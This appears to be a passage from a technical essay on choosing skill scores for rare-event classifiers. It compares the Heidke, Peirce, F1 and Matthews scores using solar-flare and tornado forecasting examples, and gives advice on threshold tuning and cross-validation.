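A more elaborate method, SMOTE, creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, compared threshold tuning with five resampling methods, four of them SMOTE or similar, on 73 datasets. These are the mean F1 scores for five of their seven classifiers:

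| Classifier | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned threshold | Best resampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.532 | 0.529 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.515 | 0.513 |
| LightGBM | 0.398 | 0.504 | 0.514 |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.477 |
| Neural network | 0.188 | 0.303 | 0.411 |

For the first four, tuning the threshold and resampling the data give nearly the same result, even though picking the best of five methods afterwards makes resampling look slightly better than it is. The neural network is different, probably because resampling improved how it ranked the cases. SMOTE raised the area under its ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, from 0.67 to 0.80. For CatBoost, the area barely changed (0.889 without SMOTE, 0.887 with it).

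Abdelhamid and Desai got similar averages over their 30 datasets and 15 kinds of model. Mean F1 was 0.556 with no treatment, 0.594 with class weights, 0.605 with SMOTE and 0.617 with a tuned threshold. The search allowed ten thresholds but only six weight settings, which may explain part of the gap between threshold tuning and class weights. The best method varied considerably from one dataset to another.

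Both studies tuned for F1, not the Heidke score, but the two scores have almost the same best threshold when positives are rare. Threshold tuning also has the practical advantage of needing only one trained model and leaving the probabilities intact for a user with different error costs. SMOTE made the probabilities markedly worse in Abdelhamid and Desai's tests, as measured by the Brier score.

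## Whether to prefer the Heidke score, the Peirce score, F1 or the Matthews coefficient

Someone who knows how harmful each kind of error is can compare models by the total harm their errors cause. The dispute over skill scores matters to everyone else, including people who run benchmarks or compare results from many studies. Solar-flare forecasters have argued about it since at least 2012, and most of the arguments used elsewhere appear in their papers in some form.

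### The Peirce score and changing base rates

The Heidke score was the usual choice in flare forecasting when Bloomfield, Higgins and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking of Solar Flare Forecasting Methods*, proposed the Peirce score as the standard instead. They argued roughly as follows:

- Different studies test on data with different ratios of flares to non-flares.
- A score for comparing studies shouldn't change when only that ratio changes.
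- The Peirce score doesn't change, but the Heidke score does.

To prove the third step, they double the number of flares and assume that the forecaster catches the same share of them. Hits and misses both double, so the factor of 2 cancels out in the hit rate but not in the Heidke formula.

Al-Ghraibah, Boucheron and McAteer (2015), in *An automated classification approach to ranking photospheric proxies of magnetic energy build-up*, forecast whether a region of the sun would flare within four hours. Their classifier had 2,269 hits, 956 misses, 11,077 false alarms and 47,671 correct rejections, for a Peirce score of 0.52 and a Heidke score of 0.21. If there had been twice as many flares, detected at the same rate, the Peirce score would still be 0.52, but the Heidke score would be 0.32. When they lengthened the forecast window from 2 to 24 hours, the Peirce score stayed near 0.5 while the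 Heidke score rose. They attribute the rise mainly to the data becoming more balanced, since more regions flare within a longer window.

The first step of the argument is true, since Bobra and Couvidat found 260.5 negatives per positive in one earlier study and 9.9 in another.

Ferro and Stephenson (2011) defend the second step more fully in *Extremal Dependence Indices*. They argue that forecasters don't control how many events occur, so that number shouldn't affect the assessment of their skill. They compare this to a medical test, which detects the same share of sick people however many fall ill. A score that depends only on H and F therefore helps a weather service judge whether its forecasts are improving from year to year.

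But this works only if the new events and non-events resemble the old ones. Ferro and Stephenson give the example of switching from summer to winter, when different physical processes may change H and F along with the base rate. Something similar seems to happen with solar flares. In *Predicting solar flares with machine learning* (2019), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained and tested a neural network separately on data from 2011–2014 and 2015–2018, and discarded negatives at random until both periods had the same ratio of positives to negatives. For flares of medium strength or above, the Peirce and Heidke scores were both clearly higher in the later period, mainly because there were fewer false alarms. For strong flares alone, the scores for the two periods largely overlapped. So using a score that doesn't depend on the base rate removes only one of the reasons results from different studies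 aren't comparable.

Fixing the ratio, as Wang and colleagues did, also makes Heidke scores comparable, and Bobra and Couvidat say that using the same ratio in every test set would be ideal. If a study reports H and F, readers can calculate the Heidke score at a different base rate themselves. For example, the classifier of Al-Ghraibah and colleagues would score 0.10 at a base rate of 2%. The argument is therefore a good reason not to compare raw Heidke scores from different studies, but it is not a reason to reject the score itself.

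The Peirce score's insensitivity to class imbalance is no reason to prefer it when all the candidate classifiers face the same test set, because the base rate is then the same for all. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and say they don't dismiss the Heidke score within a single trial, but later papers often leave out that qualification. *Operational Solar Flare Forecasting System Using an Explainable Large Language Model* (2026) relies mainly on the Peirce score, and the only reason it gives is that class imbalance doesn't affect the score.

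That is true of the score's value, but not of the weight it gives a miss, which changes with how common flares are and so keeps the value constant. In the data of Al-Ghraibah and colleagues, one miss lowers the score as much as 18 false alarms. If flares were twice as common, it would lower the score as much as nine.

Bloomfield and colleagues also tried different thresholds on a single test set of 22,276 daily records, 810 of which had an M-class flare (the second-strongest class). They applied the thresholds to the probability of such a flare, which they estimated from the type of sunspot group.

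| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Heidke | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 568 | 3,832 | 0.167 | 0.523 |
| 20% | 452 | 2,163 | 0.221 | 0.457 |
| 30% | 330 | 1,129 | 0.256 | 0.355 |
| 40% | 288 | 850 | 0.264 | 0.316 |
| 50% | 209 | 471 | 0.256 | 0.236 |

The Peirce score is highest at a threshold of 10% and the Heidke score at 40%. Lowering the threshold from 40% to 10% adds 280 hits and 2,982 false alarms, or nearly 11 false alarms per extra hit. The choice between these thresholds depends on whether that is too many false alarms.

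### Whether the Peirce score allows too many false alarms

Supporters of the Heidke score think the Peirce score often allows too many false alarms. Wang and colleagues, citing a 1990 paper by the meteorologists Doswell, Davies-Jones and Keller, argue that when events are rare, most forecasts are correct rejections, so the Peirce score is close to the hit rate. It can then be high even if most alarms are false, which makes it a poor guide to whether an alarm is reliable. The Heidke score is lower when there are many false alarms for each hit, so they consider it better for rare events.

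The first claim fits Finley's forecasts, which have a Peirce score of 0.523 and a hit rate of 0.549. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* says the two are close because correct rejections dominate. But rarity alone doesn't guarantee that they will be close. The classifier of Al-Ghraibah and colleagues had a hit rate of 0.70 but a Peirce score of only 0.52, because it wrongly flagged 19% of the negatives.

A forecaster also cannot raise the Peirce score by issuing warnings indiscriminately. Randomly changing half of that classifier's "no flare" labels to "flare" would raise the hit rate to 0.85, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate to 0.59, and the Peirce score would fall to 0.26. Extra alarms raise the score only if they are issued for cases that are more likely than average to be positive.

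The second claim is right. The same classifier raised almost five false alarms for every flare it caught, and forecast about four times as many flares as occurred. It made 12,033 errors, only 21% fewer than the 15,182 expected from random labels, which is why its Heidke score is 0.21. It was trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, which tends to produce many alarms on data where flares are rare. Ebert and Milne prove that when an event is rare and the forecaster does better than chance, the Peirce score is higher than the Heidke score if and only if false alarms outnumber misses.

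The disagreement is over whether so many false alarms are a fault. Ebert and Milne think that forecasting more events than occur is reasonable when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and CAWCR makes the same point about fog at airports. But Ebert and Milne also quote Murphy's 1991 observation that forecasters of some rare and severe events were forecasting far too many and trying to reduce the number. They don't specify how much is too much, saying that it depends on the event and on how the public reacts. Their reply is a good defence of some over-forecasting, but it doesn't establish that the Peirce score allows the right amount.

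Bobra and Couvidat favour the Peirce score but worry that it treats misses and false alarms in the same way, while Ebert and Milne praise it for treating them differently. Both descriptions are correct. The score gives equal weight to the *share* of positives missed and the *share* of negatives wrongly flagged, but when positives are rare, a single miss changes the score much more than a single false alarm does. In Bobra and Couvidat's data, one miss counts as much as 16.5 false alarms.

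They give the example of a satellite with shielding on one side. A false alarm makes the operator turn the satellite unnecessarily, while a miss may destroy it. The ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm could be much higher than 16.5, and it doesn't depend on how often flares occur.

Wang and colleagues compared their network with earlier models, including one called Deep Flare Net. These are the results for M-class and stronger flares:

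| | Deep Flare Net | Network of Wang and colleagues, tested on 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.891 | 0.685 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.128 | 0.062 |
| Precision | 0.173 | 0.311 |
| Peirce score | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| Heidke score | 0.253 | 0.394 |

The test sets may not be identical, since the published rates imply base rates of about 2.9% and 3.9%. Adjusting both to 3% gives Heidke scores of 0.26 and 0.34, so the two scores still rank the models differently. In 10,000 cases, Deep Flare Net would catch about 62 more flares and raise about 640 more false alarms, or roughly ten for each extra flare caught. That might be acceptable to a satellite operator but not to someone who has to cancel a day's work at every alarm.

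Wang and colleagues conclude that no single score is enough, and focus on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the Heidke score. Using several scores helps readers who weigh misses and false alarms differently, but tuning still requires a criterion for ranking the candidate classifiers.

Official advice doesn't settle the choice either. DTC's *METplus Practical Session Guide (Version 5.0)*, written for weather forecasters, suggests the Peirce score for frequent events and the Gilbert score for rare ones. The Gilbert score ranks models exactly as the Heidke score does. Ebert and Milne recommend the Peirce score for rare events that are also severe. Both recommendations rest on the fact that the Peirce score gives a hit more weight as events become rarer.

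*Improving Solar Flare Prediction by Time Series Outlier Detection* (2022) raises a different objection, that the Peirce score gives the same value to all models with the same difference between H and F. In an example by Ferro and Stephenson with 1,000 cases and 300 events, one system has H = 0.55 and F = 0.05, and another has H = 0.65 and F = 0.15. Both have a Peirce score of 0.50, although the second has 30 more hits and 70 more false alarms. Their Heidke scores differ, at 0.55 for the first and 0.50 for the second. But the Heidke score gives equal values to other pairs of quite different models, as any score that reduces H and F to one number must. The objection is therefore a reason to report H and F alongside whichever score is used.

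### Ebert and Milne's three requirements

Ebert and Milne make a stronger claim than Bloomfield and colleagues. They argue that the Peirce score is the only skill score in the forecasting literature that adequately measures skill at forecasting rare and severe events, because it alone meets three requirements.

The first is that a score should correct for chance. This rules out accuracy and F1, but not the Heidke score.

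The second is about what philosophers call direction of fit. Ebert and Milne borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he bought, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's notes. Forecasters are like the detective because their forecasts are supposed to match the weather. Ebert and Milne therefore keep the numbers of events and non-events fixed and let the forecasts vary when working out how well a forecaster could have done. The Peirce score fits this approach because it divides the number of forecasts that were correct through skill by the number that a perfect forecaster would have got right through skill.

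They call the Heidke score's standard for the best performance "incoherent" because it assumes that every forecast could have been right, but estimates how many would be right by chance from the number of positive forecasts actually made. Finley forecast 100 tornadoes and only 51 occurred, so with 100 tornado forecasts he could have been right at most 2,754 times out of 2,803.

Using that maximum instead gives a score that criminologists call relative improvement over chance, which is 0.53 for Finley. Ebert and Milne reject this score too, because it is perfect for any forecaster who makes no errors of one kind, however many they make of the other. They also see no reason to compare forecasters only with others who made the same number of positive forecasts, since forecasting is "not a handicap sport".

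The charge of incoherence seems to apply to one interpretation of the Heidke score. The score is also the proportional reduction in errors compared with random forecasts that have the same totals. Ebert and Milne give this second interpretation too, and have "no complaint" about it if nobody claims more. It requires no notion of best performance beyond making no errors. The score is the same number under both interpretations, so the ranking of models is also the same.

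Some critics object to precision because it takes the forecasts as given and measures how many were fulfilled. This matters less for model selection, because the events in a test set have already happened and any difference in precision between two models must come from the labels they assign. People who respond to alarms also have good reason to want to know how many are real.

The third requirement is that misses should count for more than false alarms when events are severe. Ebert and Milne illustrate it with two forecasts:

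| | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5 | 1 |
| Misses | 1 | 5 |
| Correct rejections | 500 | 500 |
| Peirce score | 0.823 | 0.498 |
| Heidke score | 0.619 | 0.619 |

The Peirce score is higher for the first forecast, which has fewer misses, while the Heidke score is the same for both. But the first table has six events and the second has ten, so this comparison could not arise when choosing between two models on one test set.

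Of the two models that tied on accuracy over the same 500 days, the one with fewer misses has the higher Peirce score (0.89 versus 0.50) and the higher Heidke score (0.74 versus 0.62).

Ebert and Milne prove in an appendix that this preference is general. When an event is rare, turning a hit into a miss lowers the Heidke score more than turning a correct rejection into a false alarm. In their second forecast, an extra miss lowers the score from 0.619 to 0.527, while an extra false alarm lowers it to 0.582, so the miss lowers it about 2.4 times as much. Their summary table still lists the Heidke score as having "no weights", which is misleading for anyone choosing between models on one test set.

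The extra miss would lower the Peirce score about 50 times as much as the extra false alarm would. So both scores meet the third requirement if it is only that misses should count for more. If the requirement also includes how much more, Ebert and Milne need a reason to prefer a ratio of 50 over 2.4, and that reason would have to be based on the harm that the errors do.

### F1 and the missing correct rejections

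F1 is very common in work on search engines and language processing. The usual objection is that it ignores correct rejections. This is less serious on a single test set, where F1 responds to correct rejections indirectly. The number of negatives is fixed, so every extra false alarm lowers F1 and means one fewer correct rejection.

F1's more serious problem is that it does not correct for chance. Labelling every case positive gives an F1 of 2s/(1+s), which is 0.04 when 2% of cases are positive and 0.67 when half are. On balanced data, a model with H = 0.55 and F = 0.15 has an F1 of 0.65, so selecting by F1 would favour labelling everything positive over using the model. The Heidke and Peirce scores are both 0.40 for the model and 0 for labelling everything positive.

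F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. For Finley's forecasts, it is 0.37 if "tornado" is the positive class and 0.98 if "no tornado" is. The Heidke, Peirce and Matthews scores are the same either way.

These problems matter less when positives are rare and everyone agrees that they are the class of interest. In lecture slides on rare events, Stephenson credits Doswell and colleagues with showing that the Heidke score approaches a formula equivalent to F1 when positives are rare. If Finley's forecasts had ten times as many correct rejections and everything else stayed the same, his Heidke score would rise from 0.355 to 0.369, almost the same as his F1 of 0.371.

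This limit helps with a case that Ebert and Milne discuss, where the number of correct rejections is unknown, hard to define or overwhelmingly large. The statistician Ian Jolliffe defended F1 for such cases. Ebert and Milne reply that if the number is unknown, it may be impossible to tell whether a forecaster does better than chance. That objection is fair when the number could be small, but a search engine's developer may know that the engine correctly left out millions of irrelevant pages without knowing exactly how many. Almost no hits would then occur by chance, and F1 would closely approximate the Heidke score.

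In their survey *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning*, Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues (2025) recommend F1 for balanced data when both kinds of error are equally important or nobody has a preference. But if the errors are equally harmful, accuracy is the right score. The best threshold for F1 is half the highest attainable F1. If that F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 0.4, which implies that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

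The survey also describes a more flexible version of F1:

Fβ = (1+β²)a / [(1+β²)a + b + β²c]

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. By the same reasoning as for F1, the best threshold is the best attainable Fβ divided by 1+β². With β = 2 and a best value of 0.6, the threshold is 0.12, and a miss counts as much as about seven false alarms. If a better model raised the best value to 0.8, a miss would count as much as about five. Choosing β therefore sets the direction of the weighting, but not exactly how many false alarms a miss counts as. Anyone who already knows what that ratio should be could use it directly.

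### The Matthews coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient has the same ad − bc in its numerator as the Heidke and Peirce scores:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)]

Ebert and Milne list the Matthews coefficient as the root mean square contingency and note that it is the geometric mean of the Peirce score and the Clayton score. The Clayton score is the share of positive predictions that are right minus the share of negative predictions that are wrong. Finley's forecasts have a Peirce score of 0.523 and a Clayton score of 0.271, so their Matthews coefficient is 0.377. Doolittle's score of December 1884 is the product of the Peirce and Clayton scores, without the square root, so it ranks models that beat chance in the same order as the Matthews coefficient.

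This relationship is one reason to like the Matthews coefficient. Neither the Peirce score nor the Clayton score can exceed 1, so if the Matthews coefficient is 0.9, each must be at least 0.81. The hit rate and the precision must then also be at least 0.81, and the false-alarm rate and the share of negative predictions that are wrong can be at most 0.19. A high Peirce score alone doesn't rule out very low precision.

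However, a high Heidke score offers the same guarantee, because the Heidke score is never higher than the Matthews coefficient for a model that beats chance. Both scores divide ad − bc by a mean of the products (a+c)(c+d) and (a+b)(b+d). The Heidke score uses the ordinary average, and the Matthews coefficient uses the geometric mean, which is never larger. The two scores are equal when the model labels as many cases positive as there really are. The guarantee is also weak at the scores forecasters of rare events usually get. A Matthews coefficient of 0.4 ensures only that precision and the hit rate are each at least 0.16.

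With rare events, the Matthews coefficient is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, while the Heidke score is close to F1, their harmonic mean. The harmonic mean falls further when one of the two is low. The scores can therefore select different models, as in this invented example with 10,000 cases:

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 200 positives | 40 | 80 |
| False alarms, out of 9,800 negatives | 0 | 120 |
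| Precision | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Hit rate | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Heidke score | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Peirce score | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The Matthews coefficient selects M, which raises no false alarms but misses four fifths of the positives. The Heidke and Peirce scores select N, which finds 40 more positives than M but raises three false alarms for each of them. N is therefore better if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

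The Matthews coefficient can also favour a model with many alarms. It gives 0.28 to Model C from the earlier examples, which had 180 hits and 1,470 false alarms, and 0.20 to a model with 40 hits and 140 false alarms. The Heidke score reverses that order, giving them 0.16 and 0.20 respectively. The Matthews coefficient penalises a model less than the Heidke score does when either precision or recall is high and the other is low.

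The Heidke score, or kappa, can also rise when errors are added, which seems like a serious defect. A classifier with one hit and ten cases in each of the other three cells of the confusion matrix has a kappa and a Matthews coefficient of −0.41. If the misses increase from ten to 1,000, kappa rises to −0.02, while the Matthews coefficient falls to −0.67.

The Matthews coefficient is the more sensible measure of how bad a very bad classifier is. But both classifiers in the example are worse than guessing, and their tables can't come from the same test set because the additional misses are additional positive cases. On a single test set, a lower hit rate or a higher false-alarm rate always lowers the Heidke score. The example is therefore a good reason not to interpret negative values of the Heidke score (kappa) too closely, but a weak reason to avoid the score when tuning a model.

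### Scoring the probabilities instead

Forecasters sometimes criticise a score for encouraging hedging, which Hogan and colleagues define as issuing a forecast that differs from one's true belief in order to get a better score. If the base rate is 2%, someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of a flare should forecast one to maximise the Peirce score, which looks like hedging. Accuracy also rewards forecasts that don't fully state the forecaster's belief, since someone who thinks the chance is 40% should forecast no flare.

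Ferro and Stephenson report that there is no agreement on what hedging means for yes/no forecasts. They cite Jolliffe's observation that any yes/no forecast differs from what the forecaster believes unless the forecaster is certain. Hedging in that sense is possible with every score in this dispute, so it is a poor reason to prefer one of them and a better reason to ask forecasters for probabilities.

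Selecting models by a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, has the advantage of separating two decisions that label scores combine. The developer first chooses the model with the best probabilities, and each user then sets a threshold according to how harmful the errors are. A road authority and a group of mountaineers could use the same avalanche model with different thresholds, and neither would have to accept a penalty for misses that was set by the base rate.

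But the Brier score has an implied price too, or rather a whole range of them. Suppose a user acts whenever the stated probability p is above a threshold t. For that threshold to be the right one, the cost of a false alarm must be to the cost of a miss as t is to 1−t, so let those be the costs. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average cost is

p²/2 if the event doesn't happen, and (1−p)²/2 if it does.

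This is exactly half the Brier score, so selecting a model by the Brier score minimises the average loss for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half of those users would consider a false alarm worse than a miss, but very few people think that about tornadoes.

The averaging can lead to the wrong model for a particular user. Suppose two models each sort 10,000 cases into two groups, and state as the probability the exact share of positives in each group:

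| | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk group | 80 cases, all positive | 2,000 cases, 198 positive |
| Lower-risk group | 9,920 cases, 120 positive | 8,000 cases, 2 positive |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0119 | 0.0180 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.0649 | 0.0664 |
| Total cost if a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms | 5,880 | 1,900 |

V scores better on both proper scoring rules, though only narrowly on log loss. For a user with a threshold of 2%, W's errors do less than a third as much harm as V's. W is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. W also has the higher Peirce score in this example, 0.81 to 0.40. A developer who knows roughly which thresholds users will want can avoid the problem by averaging the harm from errors over those thresholds only.

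Proper scoring rules also penalise probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, even if the model sorts the cases well. Model Y from the earlier examples sorted 10,000 cases into three bands and had a Brier score of 0.0136 with accurate probabilities. If it had been fitted to thinned data like those of Ji and colleagues, it would overstate the odds by a factor of nearly 8, and its Brier score would be 0.0240. That is worse than the 0.0196 for giving every case the base rate of 2%, although the bands would be just as informative. Correcting the odds is easy when the thinning ratio is known, and it makes sense to do this before comparing models, because otherwise a developer could discard a good one.

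Finally, some forecasters, like Finley, give no probabilities, and some classifiers return only a label. Treating a "yes" as a probability of 1 and a "no" as 0 doesn't help, because the Brier score then equals the error rate, as Beddar-Wiesing and colleagues note. Finley's Brier score would be 0.034, compared with 0.018 for never forecasting a tornado.

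## Computing a skill score during cross-validation

A developer who uses the Heidke score can still select the wrong model. The score from a grid search depends on the base rate of the validation data, on how the search combines results across folds and, when there are few positives, a good deal on chance.

### Thinned validation data

Many people discard negatives to save time, and some then score the candidates on the remaining data. Suppose Model B from the earlier examples competes with a Model Z that labels more cases positive. The thinned data contain 1,280 of the 9,800 negatives, chosen at random, which gives the same ratio as in the thinned flare data.

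| | Model B | Model Z |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 200 positives | 110 | 150 |
| False alarms, out of 9,800 negatives | 130 | 392 |
| Heidke score on the full data (base rate 2%) | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Expected false alarms, out of 1,280 negatives | 17 | 51 |
| Heidke score on the thinned data (base rate 13.5%) | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Thinning removes 87% of the false alarms and none of the hits. Z's 40 extra hits come with 262 extra false alarms on the full data but only 34 on the thinned data. The Heidke score is higher for B until the base rate passes about 6%, then higher for Z. Accuracy is also higher for B on the full data and for Z on the thinned data, while the Peirce score is higher for Z on both because thinning doesn't change H or F. B and Z could be the same model at two thresholds, so tuning a threshold on thinned data risks setting it too low.

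The score can be corrected by measuring H and F on the thinned data and putting them into the earlier formula, HSS = 2s(1−s)(H−F) / [s + (1−2s)r], where s is now the base rate at which the model will be used and r = sH + (1−s)F.

For Z, H is 0.75 and F is 0.04. With s = 0.02, r is 0.0542 and the score is 0.0278/0.0720, or 0.39, as on the full data. Weighting the cases does the same job. Each positive counts once and each remaining negative counts w times, where

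w = (1−s)/s × (positives in the validation data) / (negatives in the validation data)

Here w is 49 × 200/1,280, or about 7.7, so B's 17 false alarms count as 130 again.

The correction can't recover the information in the discarded cases. With a different sample of negatives, the 17 false alarms could easily have been 13 or 21, giving B a corrected score of 0.53 or 0.45. It is better to thin only the training part of each split and score the candidates on every available negative, since classifying cases usually takes much less computation than training on them.

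A single weight also works only if the negatives were thinned at random. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,800 negatives are weak flares, which cause 100 of B's false alarms, and the other 8,800 are quiet periods, which cause 30. If someone keeps 640 of each kind, B's apparent false-alarm rate is 5.2% instead of 1.3%. Weighting the two kinds separately corrects this, provided their original counts were recorded. No weighting helps if the examples within each class will look different when the model is in use.

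### Averaging over folds or pooling the counts

A grid search normally computes a score on each fold and averages the results. The alternative is to add up the four confusion-matrix counts over all folds and compute one score from the totals. For accuracy, the two methods agree if the folds are the same size. For the Heidke score they can differ a lot, because the effect of one more hit or false alarm depends on the other counts in the fold.

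In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz give the counts for a support vector machine used to find 15 relevant documents among 1,504. The next table adds Heidke scores and an invented second classifier with steadier results.

| Fold | Positives | Their model: hits, false alarms | Heidke | Rival: hits, false alarms | Heidke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3, 0 | 1.00 | 2, 1 | 0.66 |
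| 2 | 4 | 4, 1 | 0.89 | 3, 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 4 | 4, 13 | 0.37 | 3, 2 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 3, 5 | 0.49 | 3, 2 | 0.66 |
| Mean of folds | | | 0.69 | | 0.66 |
| Pooled counts | 15 | 14, 19 | 0.58 | 11, 7 | 0.66 |

Averaging the skill score across the four folds selects the first model, but pooling the folds' counts before computing the score selects its rival. The results differ because 13 of the first model's 19 false alarms fell in one fold, where they could lower only one of the four scores being averaged.

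Forman and Scholz compared the two methods by simulating ten-fold cross-validation a million times with a classifier whose true F1 they had set. Pooling was almost unbiased, but averaging gave values that were too low, especially when positives were very rare. They didn't test the Heidke score, but the result should carry over because the score nearly equals F1 when positives are rare. Suppose there are ten positives in 1,000 cases, one in each fold. A model with a true precision and hit rate of 80% then has a Heidke score of 0.80, but its expected average over the folds is only about 0.75.

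This bias affects selection because it differs between candidates. In a fold with a single positive, missing it lowers the score from 1 to 0, while a false alarm lowers it only to 0.66, so a miss lowers the score about three times as much. On the pooled counts for the same model, one more miss lowers the score only about 1.7 times as much as one more false alarm. A developer who averages is therefore in effect selecting by a slightly different score, and Forman and Scholz warn that averaging favours models that raise more false alarms.

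Pooling labels across folds is safe, but pooling probabilities is not, because each fold has its own fitted model and a probability of 0.3 from one may mean something different from 0.3 from another. In another test by Forman and Scholz, the area under the ROC curve was 92% when they averaged it over four folds and 80% when they merged the outputs into one curve. Searching for a single threshold on merged probabilities has the same problem.

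### Groups with different base rates

Pooling can also make forecasts with no skill appear skillful. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands, where the best a forecaster can do is draw a temperature at random from the local island's climate. One island is warm and the other cold, and the event to forecast is a temperature above zero.

Suppose an event happens on 84% of days on a warm island and 16% of days on a cold one. Random forecasts with the same frequencies have a Heidke score of 0 on each island. If both islands are put in one table, the base rate and the predicted-positive rate are both 50%, so the accuracy expected by chance is 50%. But the forecasts are right 73.1% of the time, which gives a Heidke score of 0.46. The score is above 0 only because the forecaster knows which island is warmer.

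The effect is large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of days with more than 5 mm of precipitation across the contiguous United States. The Gilbert score, which ranks models in the same order as the Heidke score, was 0.415 on the pooled table but about 0.28 when they divided the map into six groups by how often such days occurred and averaged the groups' scores.

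Whether to call the difference false skill is debatable, because a traveller who knew neither island would learn something from the forecasts, but a resident would learn nothing. In model selection, a candidate can be selected because it recognises which group a case belongs to, even if it is worse than its rivals at telling cases within a group apart. The group with most of the events can also dominate the pooled score. In a second example by Hamill and Juras, forecasts had no skill on one island and a Gilbert score of 0.53 on the other, where the event was much more common, and the pooled score was 0.50.

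The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because random folds are arbitrary slices of the same data, while seasons, regions or hospitals are real groups. There is no reason to score folds separately, but it can make sense to pool each group's counts over all folds, compute one score per group and average those scores. Hamill and Juras concede that small groups make such averages unreliable, so this is worth doing only where base rates differ widely and each group has a fair number of events. As a simple check, they also suggest scoring random forecasts that use each group's own event frequency. If the pooled score for these forecasts is well above 0, it gives credit for knowing how often events occur in each group.

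### When the leader is only lucky

Model B's score of 0.49 is based on 110 hits, and the bootstrap estimates how much it would vary with a different sample of cases. It draws 10,000 cases at random, with replacement, from the 10,000 in the validation data, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It computes the Heidke score of the new sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval, which for Model B would run from roughly 0.43 to 0.55. With a tenth of the data, and so only 20 positives, the interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.67, wide enough to include the scores of most candidates in a typical grid search.

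Overlapping intervals don't prove that two candidates are equally good, because both are tested on the same cases. Suppose a rival to B has 104 hits and 140 false alarms, for a score of 0.46. If the two had been tested on separate samples, the margin of error on the difference of 0.03 would be about 0.08. But suppose they give different labels to only 40 of the 10,000 cases, 22 positives and 18 negatives. The cases on which they agree hardly affect the difference, so the margin shrinks to about 0.03. That is about the size of B's lead, so chance could still just about explain it. This paired interval comes from computing both scores on every bootstrap sample and recording the difference.

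Luck inflates the best score more when the search covers many candidates. If 20 equally good candidates had independent errors in their scores as large as Model B's, the highest score would on average be about 0.05 above that candidate's true value. The exaggeration is usually smaller because real candidates make many of the same errors, but it is the reason for testing the winner on data not used in the search.

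These calculations treat every case as independent, which is often badly wrong. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) studies data that come in clusters, such as many measurements from each patient. In simulations where all cases in a cluster were strongly related, ordinary 95% intervals often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. Intervals that accounted for the clusters contained it close to 95% of the time in most settings.

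Their example with real data shows how this can change a decision. They trained a small random forest to recognise six activities from smartphone sensor data, and tested it on 25 people with several hundred measurements each. Its average F1 over the activities was 0.774, and they tested whether this exceeded a benchmark of 0.755. When they treated the measurements as independent, the standard error was 0.004 and the evidence that it did was overwhelming (p < 0.001). Accounting for the grouping of measurements by person raised the standard error to 0.020, which left no good evidence of a difference (p = 0.18).

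When only 1% of cases were positive and cases were strongly related, even the corrected intervals for F1 contained the true value only 41% of the time with 25 clusters and 80% with 200. Hong and colleagues suggest that a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole patients instead of single measurements, may do better when there are few clusters. It can't help much if the events come from only a few clusters.

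Ji and colleagues label each window of measurements by whether a major solar flare follows within 24 hours. The windows start an hour apart, so one flare can make 24 windows positive, and 200 positive windows could come from nine flares. A bootstrap for such data should draw whole solar regions or stretches of time rather than individual windows.

### Overlapping windows

The same overlap makes random folds unsafe. With five random folds, there is a 96% chance that at least one of a window's two immediate neighbours is in the training data. That neighbour nearly always has the same label too, because the two 24-hour forecast periods share 23 hours.

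The leak changes the ranking of the candidate classifiers as well as their scores, because it gives the most help to those that memorise best, such as very deep trees or a method that copies the label of the single most similar case. The Heidke score does not prevent this, because a memorised label counts as a correct prediction like any other.

Splitting by period, as Ji and colleagues did, removes nearly all of the overlap. If two periods are adjacent, some windows will still cross the boundary. Each window covers 12 hours of measurements and 24 hours of forecast, so training and validation windows should start at least 36 hours apart. A solar region can also persist across the boundary, so a cautious developer would keep all of a region's windows on one side.

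Resampling before splitting the data can also leak information from validation cases into training. Forman and Scholz mention near-duplicate cases in training and test data as a more common pitfall than the choice between averaging and pooling. Duplicating positives before the split can put exact copies of a case in both the training and validation data, and SMOTE can create artificial cases that may lie between a training case and a validation case. Resampling only the training part of each split avoids both problems.

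When folds are made from periods, their base rates will differ because flares are much more common in some years than in others. A fold from a quiet period may contain no events. Pooling the counts across folds avoids most of the problems this causes for averaging the folds' scores.

### A short procedure

1. Write down the base rate at which the model will be used.
2. Set aside a test period, and split the rest by period, region or patient, with a gap if windows overlap. Thin or resample only the training part of each split.
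3. For each candidate, collect the labels for all held-out folds and compute one Heidke score from the pooled counts, weighted to the intended base rate if necessary. If groups differ widely in base rate, check their scores separately.
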